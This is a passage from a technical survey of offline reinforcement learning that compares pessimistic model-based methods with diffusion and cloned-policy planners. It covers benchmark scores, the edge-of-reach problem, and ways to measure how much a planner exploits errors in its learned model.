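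If denoising is reversible, which requires many small steps, penalizing the change in the noise is equivalent to penalizing the change in the plans. The noise penalty is easy to compute because the KL divergence between two Gaussians has a simple formula. For example, shifting the means of 100 noise values by 0.3 each gives a KL divergence of 100 × 0.3²/2, or 4.5 nats.

The method generates only one plan at run time and doesn't steer it during denoising, so it avoids the errors of noisy evaluation and large steps. It matched or beat selection on four D4RL tasks. But when the penalty is a KL divergence, the method has the same objective as guided sampling, so it can exploit the critic in the same way.

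It also adds a second critic that predicts the first critic's rating directly from the starting noise, which avoids the computation of training through the whole denoising process. Training can correct the second critic's errors by denoising the noise and comparing the prediction with the first critic's rating of the result, but correcting the first critic's errors requires trying the plans in the real environment.

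The Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner of Jeon and colleagues keeps guidance but searches more widely. It generates a varied set of whole plans, branches off from points along them, completes each branch with guided denoising, and keeps the plan that scores best on the task's objective. This helps when following a single gradient would lead to a poor local solution, for example when gold lies off the shortest route. The user supplies the objective at planning time, so the method doesn't need another learned critic. Guidance can still make branches drift from the data, though, and choosing the highest-scoring plan will favour a drifted branch if the objective doesn't measure whether the plan is possible.

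A planner can also use a learned transition model as a guide. For every planned step, the model predicts the next state from the planned state and action, and the guide reduces the difference between that prediction and the planned next state. This targets the inconsistency that Lee and Choi measured with the true dynamics. But a transition model learned offline has errors, and following its gradient can lead to impossible transitions that the model wrongly predicts. Using the model only to reject finished plans would be safer, because its gradient couldn't create such transitions. The model could still accept an impossible plan that the sampler happened to generate.

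## Are these methods really different from pessimism?

A planner that rejects any plan inconsistent with its transition model is close to pessimism. The same could be true of most of the other alternatives, because staying within the data can lead to the same choices as assuming the worst outside it.

### A ban as an unlimited penalty

Suppose every reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so every return lies between −100 and 100. An agent that can stay within the data gets at least −100 by staying and at most 100 by leaving. If a penalty lowers the return from leaving by more than 200, the agent never leaves, so the penalty has the same effect as a ban.

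Ni and colleagues prove a more general version using robust planning, which chooses the policy with the best return in the worst of several possible worlds:

max over policies π of [ min over worlds m of J(π, m) ]

Here J(π, m) is the return of policy π in world m. Planning under a support constraint amounts to robust planning over the following worlds:

- If the log contains a state and action, every world reproduces the rewards and next states that the log records for them.
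- If it doesn't, the agent moves to an artificial state that it can never leave, where each reward can be anything from −1 to 1.

In the worst world, the artificial state gives a reward of −1 at every step forever, so any action outside the log has a value of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. This is the lowest possible value, so the planner never gains by choosing such an action over a logged one. A critic gives the same result if its estimate of the next state's value uses only logged actions. BCQ, BEAR, EMaQ and IQL, which all learn without a dynamics model, are based on this principle. The artificial state closely resembles MOReL's HALT state, although MOReL uses ensemble disagreement to determine what is unknown.

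Penalties fit into the same framework. Instead of fixing the set of worlds, Ni and colleagues let the worst case depart from the true dynamics at a price of α per nat of KL divergence. The value of what follows an action is then

−α ln E[exp(−V′/α)] ≈ E[V′] − Var[V′]/(2α)

where V′ is the value of the next state. This is the formula that made Levine's planner overvalue luck, with the signs reversed. At an α of 1, the pessimistic formula values the earlier gamble at −0.89, compared with its true average of −0.4 and the optimistic formula's 2.72. The variance in this formula comes from chance in the environment, whereas the ensembles in real methods mix chance with ignorance, so the correspondence is only approximate.

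*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that pessimistic algorithms, in turn, implicitly maximize return subject to staying within the support of the data. A pessimistic algorithm does well under many reward functions that agree on the logged data but differ elsewhere. One of these imposes a large penalty outside the data, so doing well under it requires staying within the support.

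These results don't make the imagined worlds believable, since an untried turn of the steering wheel doesn't lead to a state with no exit. Robust planning normally relies on the set of worlds containing the true one. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) explains that if the set does so with probability 1 − δ, the worst-case return is a lower bound on the real return with at least that probability. The artificial state can't invalidate this bound, because no real outcome is worth less than −100. The set's weakness is that every world in it matches the log exactly for logged actions, even those that appear only once.

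### Amount of data and size of error

Suppose a log records plays on three slot machines, each of which pays 1 or nothing. The last column gives the lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval for the win rate.

| Machine | Plays | Win rate | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 50% | 45% |
| Second | 100 | 70% | 56% |
| Third | 1 | 100% | 0% |

An agent that imitates the data mostly plays the first machine. A pure support constraint permits all three machines, so an agent under that constraint plays the third because of a single win. A pessimistic agent compares the lower ends of the machines' estimated ranges and plays the second.

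According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), the pessimist loses at most the width of the best machine's interval if the intervals are correct. An agent that trusts the estimates can lose far more, because a large error on any machine can mislead it. Pessimism also doesn't require staying near the behaviour policy, which played the second machine only 10% of the time. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves its guarantees without limiting how far the learned policy departs from the behaviour policy.

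A density threshold of 1% would exclude the third machine and lead to the same choice as pessimism. The two methods often agree when a model learns each state and action separately. The bound on the model's error then shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so rare actions are also uncertain ones. Density can be a poor guide to error when the model generalizes between states, or when some outcomes are harder to predict than others.

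Suppose a planner has a density limit of 0.01 and must choose between two regions, each with a predicted return of 1. A pessimistic planner subtracts the model error from that return.

| Region | Density | Model error | Passes density limit | Return minus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.01 | No | 0.99 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.50 |

Region A could be a straight, empty road that few drivers took, and region B a busy junction where the outcome depends on what other drivers intend. The density rule checks whether data exist, so it admits only B. The error penalty depends on whether the model is wrong, so it favours A, where the outcome is easier to predict.

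However, the example gives the pessimistic planner the true errors, which a real planner must estimate. The networks in an ensemble may disagree about A, where data is scarce, even if their average prediction is accurate, and may all make the same wrong prediction about B, where data is plentiful. A penalty based on disagreement could then favour B, just as the density rule does. MOPO's penalty, which uses the spread each network predicts, would do better at the junction if the errors there come from unpredictable outcomes.

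Building the pessimism into the model doesn't remove this difficulty. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) trains a dynamics model to predict a next state whose value is close to the lowest in a set of plausible next states. At a discount factor of 0.99, the paper's bound allows the critic to overestimate an action's value by up to 99 times the model's largest error on simulated data. The simulated data can include states far from the logged data, where nobody can check the error.

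### MOPP: sample widely, then prune

*Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (Zhan, Zhu and Xu, 2021) argues that MBOP is too restrictive because it samples so close to its cloned policy. If the log comes from a poor policy, the clone will rarely suggest good actions, and the planner will have little to choose from because the candidates are similar. The paper also argues that a dynamics model may be accurate where data is sparse if the dynamics there are simple, as in region A.

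Their planner, MOPP, therefore samples more widely than the clone would and uses uncertainty to remove bad plans:

1. It learns ensembles of dynamics models and cloned policies. Each cloned policy predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every part of the action.
2. It scales up the standard deviations until the largest equals a chosen value σ. If they are 0.1 and 0.05 and σ is 0.5, they become 0.5 and 0.25.
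3. At each step of a candidate plan, it samples several actions and keeps the one with the highest value under a critic of the behaviour policy.
4. It discards any plan that contains a step where two dynamics models disagree by more than a threshold, using MOReL's measure of disagreement.
5. If fewer than 20% of the plans survive, it restores the least uncertain of the rejected ones until it has 20%.
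6. It averages the remaining plans with weights based on predicted return, as MBOP does.

MOPP combines a behaviour prior with a pessimistic filter. Zhan and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the 85th percentile of disagreement in the log, so 15% of logged steps would fail. The filter is stricter for whole plans: if steps failed independently, only 20% of ten-step plans made of typical logged steps would pass. MOPP's fifth step makes the filter more lenient by keeping some plans even when all of them are uncertain.

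The table gives average normalized scores over the three D4RL robots. "Mixed" is an older name for medium-replay.

| Data | MBOP | MOPP | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.4 | 9.8 | 20.2 |
| Medium | 44.8 | 52.4 | 29.4 |
| Mixed | 21.5 | 31.3 | 53.2 |
| Medium-expert | 77.1 | 98.2 | 43.9 |

MOPP beats MBOP on ten of the twelve datasets. It scores 80.7 to MBOP's 41.0 on Walker2d's medium data, but 31.8 to MBOP's 48.8 on Hopper's. On three of the four HalfCheetah datasets, the two methods' scores differ by less than a point. On twelve Adroit datasets, MOPP averages 54.5 and MBOP 41.2.

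MOPP also has a more flexible clone and chooses actions with a critic, so these scores don't prove that MBOP's narrow sampling was the problem. An ablation on Walker2d's medium-expert data tests this more directly. Raising σ from 0.01 to 0.5 improved returns, and pruning helped at 0.5. At a σ of 1, performance fell, and pruning no longer worked because too few good plans were left. An intermediate disagreement threshold did better than a very strict or very loose one. MBOP can therefore be too restrictive, but the right amount of freedom varies by dataset. Zhan and colleagues chose σ values from 0.05 to 1.15 for the locomotion tasks.

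### Training for many possible worlds

Ni and colleagues want to do without both penalties and support constraints. Their method, NEUBAY, takes the Bayesian approach of their slot-machine agent, which did well on average over all the models that fit the log, and applies it to robots:

1. It trains 100 dynamics models on the log and treats each as one way the world might be.
2. It starts a simulated trajectory from a logged state, together with everything that happened earlier in that episode.
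3. It picks one model at random and uses it for the whole trajectory.
4. The agent, a recurrent network with a memory of the episode, chooses actions without knowing which model it is in. To do well in all of them, it has to learn to work out from experience how its current world behaves.
5. The trajectory stops when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the log.
6. The agent and a critic learn from a mixture of logged and simulated data.

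NEUBAY stops simulating when the agent reaches an uncertain region and uses the critic to estimate the remaining return, whereas MOReL penalizes the agent for getting there. NEUBAY's cutoff is still a kind of support constraint on the training data, because the agent never trains far beyond the region where the models agree. The agent can also exploit an error that all 100 models share.

Simulated trajectories in NEUBAY are unusually long. On most tasks, a quarter of them last at least 64 steps, and some last hundreds. To keep prediction errors from growing out of control, Ni and colleagues normalize the signals inside each network, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without this normalization, predicted states in a HalfCheetah test diverged after about ten steps.

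NEUBAY achieved the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, although only three of those leads were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, and on 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderately varied data. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets where the behaviour was of medium quality but covered little of the environment. For example, it scored 106.4 on Walker2d's medium data, where the best earlier result was 95.5, but 54.2 on Hopper's, where the best was 110.8.

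Ni and colleagues also changed one part at a time. The table gives average scores on D4RL locomotion, NeoRL (a benchmark with the same robots but less varied data), Adroit and AntMaze. It leaves out Adroit and AntMaze tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero. The variant in the third column subtracts a penalty from simulated rewards, and the one in the last column stops trajectories much sooner, at the 90th percentile of logged disagreement.

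| Tasks | NEUBAY | With penalty (λ = 1) | Without memory | Shorter trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 73.1 | 75.8 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL | 64.7 | 58.3 | 66.8 | 16.7 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 1.9 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 32.7 |

NEUBAY needs memory to adapt during an episode, but removing memory lowers its scores only a little on D4RL locomotion and slightly raises them on NeoRL. Much of its success on these tasks must therefore come from something other than adaptation. The pessimism penalty lowers scores on average, but with a suitable λ it raises the score on Hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8. As is common on these benchmarks, Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment. They suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical.

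Long trajectories matter most on three of the four benchmarks. This is surprising if model error is the main danger, because errors accumulate with every simulated step. With shorter trajectories, the critic's estimates rose far above the returns the agent earned.

### Failures that remain with a perfect model

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason why short simulated trajectories can fail even without model errors. Methods like MOPO start each simulated trajectory from a logged state and run it for only a few steps. They then train the critic with the update

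Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. The update changes the value of s but takes the value of s′ on trust.

Suppose the log covers positions 0 to 10 on a line, the agent moves at most one position per step, and each simulated trajectory lasts five steps. The agent can reach positions 11 to 14 before the last step, but it can reach 15 only on the last step. The critic uses its estimate for 15 to update 14 but never updates 15 itself. Sims and colleagues call such a state edge-of-reach. If the critic wrongly values 15 at 1,000, the error adds about 951 to the value of position 10, and the policy learns to head for 15. Because a neural network generalizes, raising the value of 14 can also raise the estimate for 15, and the values can then grow without limit.

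To test this explanation, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics with the true ones and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged. Uncertainty penalties are then zero, so MOPO, MOBILE and similar methods become the same algorithm. The table gives average scores over the medium, mixed and medium-expert data. RAVL is their own method.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
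|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

A perfect model made MOBILE much worse on Hopper and Walker2d. Model error can't explain this, so the penalty must have been preventing some other failure. Sims and colleagues also trained an agent in a learned model without a penalty. The critic's values exceeded 10 billion, which would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the simulated rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones. In a simple task where a point moves on a plane, correcting the critic at 0.4% of states prevented the collapse.

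This changes how we should read some of the evidence for pessimism. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, Yu and colleagues reported a score of 7.6 for MBPO, which uses a learned model without a penalty. Sims and colleagues' unpenalized agent scored 7.7 with the true dynamics, so MBPO's failure there may have had little to do with exploiting the model. The results differ much more on Hopper, where MBPO scored 56.0 and the agent with the true dynamics scored 6.1.

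RAVL is itself pessimistic, but about the critic instead of the dynamics. It trains at least ten critics and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state, which lowers the value of states where the critics disagree. Sims and colleagues suggest that dynamics penalties work by accident, because edge-of-reach states also tend to lie far from the data. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the critics' disagreement was only 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets, so this is at best part of the explanation. Sims and colleagues also acknowledge that dynamics models for these benchmarks are very accurate, and model errors may matter more elsewhere.

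The problem affects methods that train a critic on short simulated trajectories and rely on its estimates at the end. The methods in question fall into several groups:

- **MOPO and MOBILE** are directly exposed if their penalties vanish. Sims and colleagues include MOReL too, but it can simulate up to 500 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, a critic's error at the end of 500 steps counts for less than 1% of its size, compared with 95% after five steps.
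- **Tumay and colleagues' method** also trains a policy inside a learned model, but its density penalty wouldn't disappear if the model became perfect. It could therefore still discourage edge-of-reach states, though the true-dynamics experiment didn't include it.
- **MAC and NEUBAY** reduce the problem with long trajectories. Park and colleagues use chunks of actions for this purpose, since a 100-step trajectory then needs only ten predictions from the model.
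- **C-LAP and BREMEN** also train policies inside a learned model, so their exposure depends on trajectory length and on how much they rely on a critic at the end. The edge-of-reach problem could help explain why C-LAP's returns collapsed without its limit on latent actions.
- **MBOP, MOPP and Diffuser** don't train a critic on simulated trajectories, so they avoid this feedback loop, though their value functions and guides can still overrate plans.

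## How much capability do these methods give up?

When Diffuser appeared in 2022, staying near the data seemed to sacrifice little performance. Janner and colleagues compared it with earlier methods on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, which were the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert logs for each of three simulated robots. The table gives average normalized scores.

| Method | Approach | Average |
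|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Pessimistic training in a learned model | 42.1 |
| MBOP | Planning around a cloned policy | 47.8 |
| Behaviour cloning | Imitation | 51.9 |
| MOReL | Pessimistic training in a learned model | 72.9 |
| IQL | Critic and policy, no dynamics model | 77.0 |
| Diffuser | Guided diffusion planning | 77.5 |
| CQL | Pessimistic critic, no dynamics model | 77.6 |
| Trajectory Transformer | Search with a sequence model | 78.9 |

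Diffuser nearly matched the best methods and beat both pessimistic methods that use a dynamics model. MBOP's planning added about 15 points to the cloned policy that Argenson and Dulac-Arnold trained, which averages 32.3 on these datasets. MBOP appears to do worse than imitation, but the imitation scores in that comparison come from a different implementation.

### Locomotion scores since 2022

The ranking has since changed. In 2026, Ni and colleagues collected scores for recent pessimistic methods that use a dynamics model, and An and Zhou did the same for diffusion planners. The averages in the table below cover the same nine datasets as before. VIPO, from 2025, has the highest average among the pessimistic methods. The table also includes NEUBAY, which has no penalty, and Diffusion-QL, a diffusion policy that does not plan.

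| Method | Medium-expert | Medium | Medium-replay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 99.7 | 65.6 | 67.3 | 77.5 |
| Diffusion Veteran | 104.0 | 72.3 | 74.2 | 83.5 |
| DPDP | 105.1 | 73.2 | 75.3 | 84.5 |
| Diffusion-QL | 105.2 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 88.8 |
| MOPO (newer scores) | 95.1 | 73.3 | 87.1 | 85.2 |
| NEUBAY | 115.0 | 79.7 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| MOBILE | 112.0 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 96.7 |
| VIPO | 113.6 | 93.6 | 95.1 | 100.8 |

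VIPO leads DPDP by about 16 points on average. The gap is 8 or 9 points on the medium-expert data, where the log contains expert behaviour, and about 20 points on the other two kinds of data. Diffusion planners have improved slowly on these tasks. The planners in An and Zhou's comparison all average between 77.5 and 84.6, and DPDP adds only about one point to the planner it builds on.

The loss of capability is clearest on HalfCheetah's medium data. These data come from a partly trained robot, and a plan that closely resembles its running can't be much faster. Imitation scores 42.6, Diffuser 42.8 and MBOP 44.6, so neither planner improves much on copying the data. The best diffusion planner, a version of DPDP, reaches 51.9, while the nine pessimistic model-based methods in Ni and colleagues' table score between 54.2 and 84.3.

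Pessimism itself doesn't explain the pessimistic methods' advantage, because NEUBAY scores 78.6 on the same data without a penalty. Diffusion-QL imitates the logged behaviour, as the planners do, but it makes no plan and still scores 52.4, so planning doesn't explain the planners' lower scores. A learned dynamics model helps but isn't essential for doing better, since EDAC scores 65.9 with a pessimistic ensemble of critics and no dynamics model.

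### Why the scores are hard to compare

MOPO's average doubled between the two tables, from 42.1 to 85.2. The most likely causes are better tuning by later researchers and a revised version of the datasets. With the newer scores, MOPO beats Diffuser by 8 points instead of losing by 35. Much of Diffuser's apparent advantage over pessimism in 2022 may therefore have come from comparing it with old MOPO results.

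Researchers in this field usually copy the scores of rival methods from earlier papers, and the copied scores differ. On Hopper's medium-expert data, MOPO scores 23.7 in the Diffuser paper, 51.7 in the MBOP paper and 81.6 in Ni and colleagues' table. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold say they took the MBOP paper's figure from the MOPO paper, so 23.7 and 51.7 may come from different versions of the MOPO paper. In the Diffuser paper, Janner and colleagues name a source for every other method whose scores they copied, but not for MOPO.

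Even imitation's reported scores on the same dataset vary, from 15 in the MBOP paper to 52.5 in the Diffuser paper and 111.9 in An and Zhou's. CQL averages 77.6 on the nine datasets according to Janner and colleagues and 63.9 according to An and Zhou, a difference that comes mostly from the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d. A new method can therefore look better or worse depending on which published baseline scores it is compared with.

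The error margins aren't comparable either. On Hopper's medium data, Diffuser scores 74.3 ± 1.4 and MBOP scores 48.8 ± 26.8. Diffuser's margin is a standard error over 150 planning runs, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17, while MBOP's margin is a standard deviation.

The methods also differ in how they were tuned. Janner and colleagues used a guidance scale of 0.1 on every task except Hopper's medium-expert data, where they used 0.0001. The guide probably had little effect at a thousandth of the usual scale, which would mean that most of Diffuser's 103.3 on that dataset came from imitating good logged data. NEUBAY's scores also depend on tuning in the real environment.

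Differences of a few points between families therefore mean little. The gap on HalfCheetah's medium data is harder to dismiss, because all nine pessimistic scores are higher than any diffusion planner's.

### Mixed and random data

MBOP's results vary widely between datasets. It scores 105.9 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the highest score for that dataset in the 2022 table, but only 12.4 on Hopper's medium-replay data, where MOPO scores 67.5. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold blame the cloned policy, which averages distinct behaviours, and suggest replacing it with a model that can represent several.

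Diffuser has such a model, and it scores 93.6 on the same Hopper data. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, it scores 70.6 to MBOP's 9.7. Both results support their explanation. The result on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data does not, because MBOP scores 42.3 and Diffuser 37.7, even though MBOP's cloned policy is useless on its own. One possible reason is that an episode ends when the robot falls in Hopper and Walker2d, whereas HalfCheetah can keep going after a bad action. Averaging may do less damage when the planner has time to recover.

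Data from a random policy are a harder test, because imitating them achieves almost nothing. Janner et al., Guo et al., and An and Zhou all leave these datasets out of their locomotion tests. The table gives the scores that Ni et al. list for methods that train in a learned model. ADMPO is another pessimistic method from 2025.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
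| MOPO (newer scores) | 38.5 | 31.7 | 7.4 | 25.9 |
| MOBILE | 39.3 | 31.9 | 17.9 | 29.7 |
| NEUBAY | 37.0 | 24.5 | 34.1 | 31.9 |
| VIPO | 42.5 | 33.4 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| ADMPO | 45.4 | 32.7 | 22.2 | 33.4 |

These scores are low, but MBOP averages only 8.4 on random data. A policy trained in a learned model can do better because random actions still show how the robot's body responds, which lets the dynamics model predict the results of action sequences that aren't in the data. On HalfCheetah, the penalty hardly mattered. In the older scores that Argenson and Dulac-Arnold list, MOPO gets 31.9 and MBPO, which has no penalty, gets 30.7.

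Random data is harder for a model of whole trajectories to use. Suppose one in ten random actions suits a running robot. A 32-step plan made only of suitable actions then has probability 10⁻³² under the logged data, and always choosing such plans gives a KL divergence of about 74 nats from that data. A support constraint on single actions would allow the same plan, since each of its actions is common. Diffusion planners should therefore do poorly on random data unless the guidance is strong enough to outweigh the influence of the logged data, but strong guidance also makes exploitation and drift more likely.

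### Mazes, kitchens and new goals

Diffusion planners do much better when the agent has to reach a distant goal, as in AntMaze, or complete several tasks in sequence, as in Kitchen. Fu and colleagues included some complete solutions in the "partial" Kitchen dataset but none in the "mixed" one, so an agent with the mixed data has to stitch parts of different demonstrations together. Lu and colleagues give these scores:

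| Method | Kitchen, partial | Kitchen, mixed | AntMaze (4 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 33.8 | 47.5 | 0.0 |
| CQL | 49.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 |
| IQL | 46.3 | 51.0 | 57.1 |
| Diffusion-QL | 65.5 | 55.1 | 80.5 |
| Diffuser | 55.7 | 52.5 | 13.3 |
| Decision Diffuser | 56.5 | 75.0 | 3.0 |
| Diffusion Veteran | 94.0 | 73.6 | 83.2 |

Diffusion Veteran nearly solves Kitchen when the data contain complete solutions. It scores about 20 points lower on the mixed data, where it has to stitch together parts of different trajectories, but still beats Diffusion-QL there by 18 points. Decision Diffuser appears to stitch equally well, with a score of 75, but Guo and colleagues report 65.

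The early planners did very badly in AntMaze, so generating trajectories isn't enough by itself to do well there. DPDP averages 85.7 on four AntMaze datasets, 4.5 points more than the planner it builds on. Most of that gain comes from one large maze, where the score rose from 79.5 to 92.8.

Methods that train in a learned dynamics model have the opposite pattern of strengths. Of those that Ni and colleagues list, LEQ does best on AntMaze, averaging 64.9 across six datasets, while NEUBAY averages 28.8. These averages aren't directly comparable with DPDP's because they include two extra datasets that use a smaller maze. Ni and colleagues attribute the weak AntMaze results to narrow data, rewards that come only at the goal, and the difficulty of modelling the robot's contact with the ground.

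Staying near the data evidently sacrifices little capability in these mazes, because the logged robot can already walk and the agent mainly has to choose where to go. But on HalfCheetah's medium data, the agent has to learn to run faster than the logged robot ever did. Stitching can combine familiar steps into a new route, but it can't make the robot run faster if the log contains no faster strides.

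Choosing among imitated actions has the same limit. An and Zhou tested a simple alternative to DPDP that samples several actions that fit the planned next state and executes the one a critic rates highest. This helped in locomotion but only a little in Maze2D, where both versions of DPDP did better in every maze. They point out that if good actions are rare, finding one takes many samples, and drawing more samples also raises the risk of choosing an action the critic overrates.

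Park and colleagues took their manipulation tasks and giant maze from OGBench, a newer benchmark that requires longer sequences of behaviour. Some of its datasets contain only short trajectories, which the agent must join to reach distant goals. On OGBench's Scene tasks, Park and colleagues' run-time planner nearly always failed, while MAC nearly always succeeded. Both sample from models of logged behaviour, so staying near the data can't explain the difference.

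Planners have an advantage when the goal changes, because Diffuser and MBOP can pursue new goals without retraining. But the logged data has to be varied enough, as illustrated by MBOP's walking robot, which was biased toward moving forward.

### Decisions per second

Planning at run time also takes computation. Using one processor core and one graphics card, MBOP made 106 decisions per second on the Walker task when planning 4 steps ahead, and 40 when planning 40 steps ahead. According to Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, 23 episodes of this task last about ten minutes, which works out at roughly 40 steps per second. MBOP could therefore control the robot in real time even with the longest horizon.

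Diffuser couldn't. Guo and colleagues measured the speed of three diffusion planners on D4RL's locomotion tasks:

| Planner | Seconds per decision | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Diffuser | 1.65 | 0.6 |
| Diffuser | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| Temporal Diffusion Planner | 0.09 | 11.6 |

At 40 steps per second, a robot would take about 29 steps while Diffuser chose one action. Benchmark scores don't reflect this delay because the simulator waits for each decision. Even Guo and colleagues' Temporal Diffusion Planner, which updates its previous plan, would need to be more than three times faster to keep up. These comparisons are rough because the robots and hardware differ.

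Reusing plans is also riskier with poor data. Guo and colleagues tested replanning from scratch at fixed intervals of 1 to 32 steps on the Hopper datasets. The interval hardly mattered with medium-expert data, but long intervals clearly lowered scores with medium and medium-replay data. On the medium-replay data, replanning at every step also did worse than replanning less often, perhaps because frequent changes of plan made the robot's movements less smooth.

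Wang and colleagues' one-step planner avoids most of the computation that denoising requires. DPDP has two versions. The first combines the outputs of existing networks each time it chooses an action. With its default settings of ten denoising steps and one correction at each intermediate level, that takes 57 network evaluations, in addition to making the plan. The second runs faster because it trains a single network to imitate the combination. Its average score is slightly lower than the first version's in locomotion and Maze2D but higher in AntMaze.

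Policies trained with MOPO or MOBILE don't plan at run time, so each decision takes only one pass through a small network. The computation happens during training instead, and most of it must be repeated for a new objective.

### How to measure exploitation

None of these scores measure how much a method exploits errors in its model. A planner can choose plans that its model overrates and still score well if the plans are good enough. The density-constrained hopper that stood still avoided most failures but achieved almost nothing. Measuring exploitation requires comparing the planner's predictions with what actually happened.

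The gap between predicted and achieved return points to exploitation only if it is larger for the chosen plans than for random candidates. Suppose two planners produce these returns:

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen plan, predicted | 110 | 110 |
| Chosen plan, achieved | 80 | 80 |
| Random candidates, predicted | 60 | 70 |
| Random candidates, achieved | 55 | 40 |

Both planners overestimate the return of their chosen plans by 30 points. Planner B also overestimates random candidates by 30, so its model is too optimistic in general. Planner A overestimates random candidates by only 5, so the other 25 points come from choosing plans that the model overrates. Planner A's search is still useful, because its chosen plan achieves 80 and a random one achieves only 55. Repeating the test with more candidates or a higher guidance scale would show whether further search starts to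 lower the achieved return.

Diffuser's return predictor uses a discount factor of 0.997, so for a robot that earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps, a perfect predictor would give about 317, while the benchmark score would be 1,000. A test that compares families must therefore use the same discount and number of steps for the predicted and actual returns. It must also execute the plan as written, since replanning after the first action would measure a different sequence of decisions. In a random environment, each plan needs many trials, and the gap between the two returns will still partly reflect the planner's preference for lucky outcomes.

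For a pessimistic method, the predicted return should exclude the penalty, because a heavy penalty could push it below the real return even when the policy exploits the model. MOPO and similar methods don't make plans, but one can run their policies from the same state in the learned model and in the real environment and compare the returns.

The second useful measure is the share of chosen plans that the agent can't carry out. In a maze, researchers can count routes that pass through walls. For a robot, they can apply each planned action in the true simulator and check whether the next state is close enough to the planned one. Lee and Choi measured both for Diffuser, with and without their correction. In the maze, however, they checked whether any candidate plan was impossible, whereas exploitation depends on whether the planner chooses an impossible one.

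The cross-family tables above contain only returns. For variants of their own method, Ni and colleagues also compared the critic's average estimate on the logged data with the agent's performance. With the shortest simulated trajectories, scores fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets. The inflated estimates showed that the critic was badly wrong, whereas the low scores alone could have meant that the agent hadn't learned enough. Similar measurements for Diffuser, MBOP and MOBILE on the same datasets would show whether the planners' lower locomotion scores at least come with less exploitation.

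Both measures need the real environment or an accurate simulator. Someone with only logged data can predict the return of a new plan but can't observe its actual return.
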